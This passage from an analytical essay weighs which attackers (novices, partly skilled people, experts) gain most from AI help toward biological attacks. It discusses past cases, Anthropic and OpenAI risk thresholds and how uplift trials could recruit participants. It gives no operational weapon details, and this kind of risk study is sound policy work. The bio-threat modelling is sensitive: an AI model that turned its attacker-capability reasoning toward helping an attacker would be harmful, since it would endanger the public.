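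Montague says Sandberg and Nelson concluded that the numerous weak attackers pose most of the danger. They claim this in their abstract only for short chains, so the two papers disagree less than he suggests. His claim that the hard step is at least tens of thousands of times harder than earlier ones is also a judgement, not a measurement. The argument is most convincing for new organisms and applies less to known ones. Righetti, who considers known viruses, assumes that a completed attack would cause an epidemic about 20% of the time, whoever carried it out. Both the experts and the forecasters who reviewed the report thought this chance should differ between skill groups.

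Righetti's sum leaves out states and terrorist organisations, partly because lone attackers are among the least able today, so AI has more room to change what they can do. That is a sensible reason to study lone attackers, but a sum that omits organised groups can't show that lone attackers matter more. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni quotes an article in which Rebecca Hersman, a former American defence official, and Cassidy Nelson complain that the field concentrates too heavily on a lone attacker with a virus.

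### Who were the attackers in the past?

People who think novices get too much attention often point to history. Aum Shinrikyo's weapons team included trained scientists. Bruce Ivins, the FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters, researched anthrax at an American military laboratory. Righetti cites a database with 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, about half of whom appear to have had a STEM degree. By Righetti's headcounts, STEM graduates are about 9% of the people with enough money, so they would be roughly ten times as likely per person to appear in the database as everyone else.

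Thirteen cases is a small number, and the database can't include plots that nobody discovered. More importantly, the people in these cases tried without AI, so the cases are evidence about the baseline risk. A group can account for most of that risk and still gain little from AI. An anthrax researcher, for example, could have learned little about anthrax from a chatbot. Aum Shinrikyo's scientists are a better reason to look beyond novices, because they were trained and willing but still failed.

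Past cases may also include few novices because novices couldn't do the work. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a forum essay, says bioterrorism is rare mostly because of technological limits and predicts that many people would be motivated to commit it if the technology were widely available. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* adds that members of terrorist groups are rarely elite scientists, and that AI lets less-trained people do things that used to require experts.

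Biological attacks may also be rare because hardly anyone wants to cause an epidemic. Most terrorists don't try to kill as many people as possible, a disease might spread to the people they claim to fight for, and bombs are easier. If lack of motive is the main reason, making the work easier would add fewer attackers than the essay suggests. The historical record can't settle this, because both explanations predict very few attacks.

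### Who gains first?

Concentrating on novices may also mean that the warning comes too late. By the time novices succeed in a trial, more skilled people may already have had dangerous help for a long time.

The violin example partly supports this. If people again hand over any knowledge step that the AI does better, these are their completion rates as it improves:

| AI's accuracy on knowledge steps | Novice | Partly skilled person | Expert |
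| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 0.008% | 0.3% | 18.4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 4.5% | 18.4% |
| 80% | 0.5% | 18.4% | 18.4% |
| 95% | 0.9% | 30.9% | 30.9% |

Here the partly skilled person's gains are the early warning. An expert who could catch every AI mistake would also gain early, reaching 26% with the AI that is right only half the time. So experts gain early only if they are very good at catching its mistakes, and the radiologists who followed bad suggestions show that expertise doesn't guarantee this.

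This argument is compatible with the one about numbers. Novices might eventually cause most of the extra harm, while trials with partly skilled people give the first sign of it. That sign is useful only if developers see it early enough to act. Developers had already released newer models by the time Hong and colleagues published their laboratory trial.

### How developers divide people by skill

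AI companies build assumptions about skill into their safety policies. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has two levels, High and Critical. The OpenAI wording below is from the April 2025 version.

| Threshold | Whom the model would help | What they could make |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People or groups with a basic technical background | Known weapons |
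| OpenAI, High | "Novices", including anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Known threats |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Well-resourced teams that lack very specialised expertise | New weapons |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts | Highly dangerous new threats |

OpenAI's Critical level also covers a model that could complete the whole process without people.

In the formula, the lower thresholds correspond to more people and less harm per success than the upper ones. Both companies' lower thresholds include people who would count as partly skilled in the cake example. A trial that excludes everyone with practical experience therefore tests only the least skilled of the people these lower thresholds describe.

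A threshold also differs from the risk sum in that a model crosses it only once. Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give the kind of help described in CB-1, the lower threshold, so its assessments now concentrate on CB-2. But the risk from less-skilled people can keep growing after a model passes CB-1. With Righetti's central values, raising STEM graduates' laboratory success from 11% to 50% would add about 2.4 percentage points to the annual chance of an epidemic, compared with about 1 point for the whole first scenario.

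Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from 2026, doesn't cross CB-2. Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence agreed that this was probably right, but criticised how the company had reached its decision:

- **Few experts.** Much of the conclusion rests on the subjective judgement of what may be fewer than ten specialists, with only three assessing the model's help with chemical weapons.
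- **A possible underestimate.** In one computer-based biology test, the reviewers think the human participants had 2 to 10 times the resources that the model had. The model might have scored higher with a larger budget.
- **No outside check.** Anthropic gave outside organisations an early version of the model to test for other dangers, but has disclosed no such assessment for chemical and biological weapons.

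The reviewers had only the evidence that Anthropic chose to publish, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The small number of specialists is partly unavoidable, since few people have the expertise that CB-2 concerns. Scarcity is much less of an excuse for the lower threshold, because people with a basic technical background are easy to find.

### Whom should trials recruit?

Going by the formula alone, novices' gain is the most important one to measure accurately. In the invented example, an error of one percentage point in novices' gain changes the total by 3 successes, which is more than the gains of all three groups add in total. The same error for partly skilled people changes the total by 0.03.

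Unfortunately, completion among novices is also the hardest thing to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gains in the example, a trial would need roughly these numbers of people:

| Group | Completion rate without AI → with AI | People needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novices | 0.008% → 0.34% | 4,900 |
| Partly skilled people | 0.3% → 12.3% | 120 |
| Experts | 18.4% → 26.2% | 880 |

A practical programme would therefore measure different things in each group. With novices, researchers could test the hands-on steps separately, because the risk sum is so sensitive to those steps, and record how long people take as well as whether they succeed. With partly skilled people, they could measure whether participants complete a whole harmless project, since a trial of realistic size would probably detect a large gain in this group. The programme should also include experts, mainly to find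 out whether AI lets them do something more harmful, and less to find out whether it helps them finish.

The laboratory trials published so far have not tested partly skilled people, only novices. Anthropic has tested biologists with PhDs outside their specialities, but only on written plans. One reason for the gap may be that it is easier to recruit a uniform group of novices. People with "some laboratory experience" can differ enormously in skill, so in a small trial chance could easily put the better ones in the same group.

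Researchers can reduce this problem by having each person do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order, much as Basque and colleagues did with reverse engineers. This works less well if people learn something from the first task that helps with the second, or if one task is harder, so researchers would need to vary which task comes with AI.

They should also record what each person lacks. The cabinetmaker has manual skill but lacks knowledge. Someone who has studied the theory but never worked in a laboratory might gain very little from written advice. If a trial grouped both kinds of people under "some biology training", their average result could be a modest gain that describes neither.
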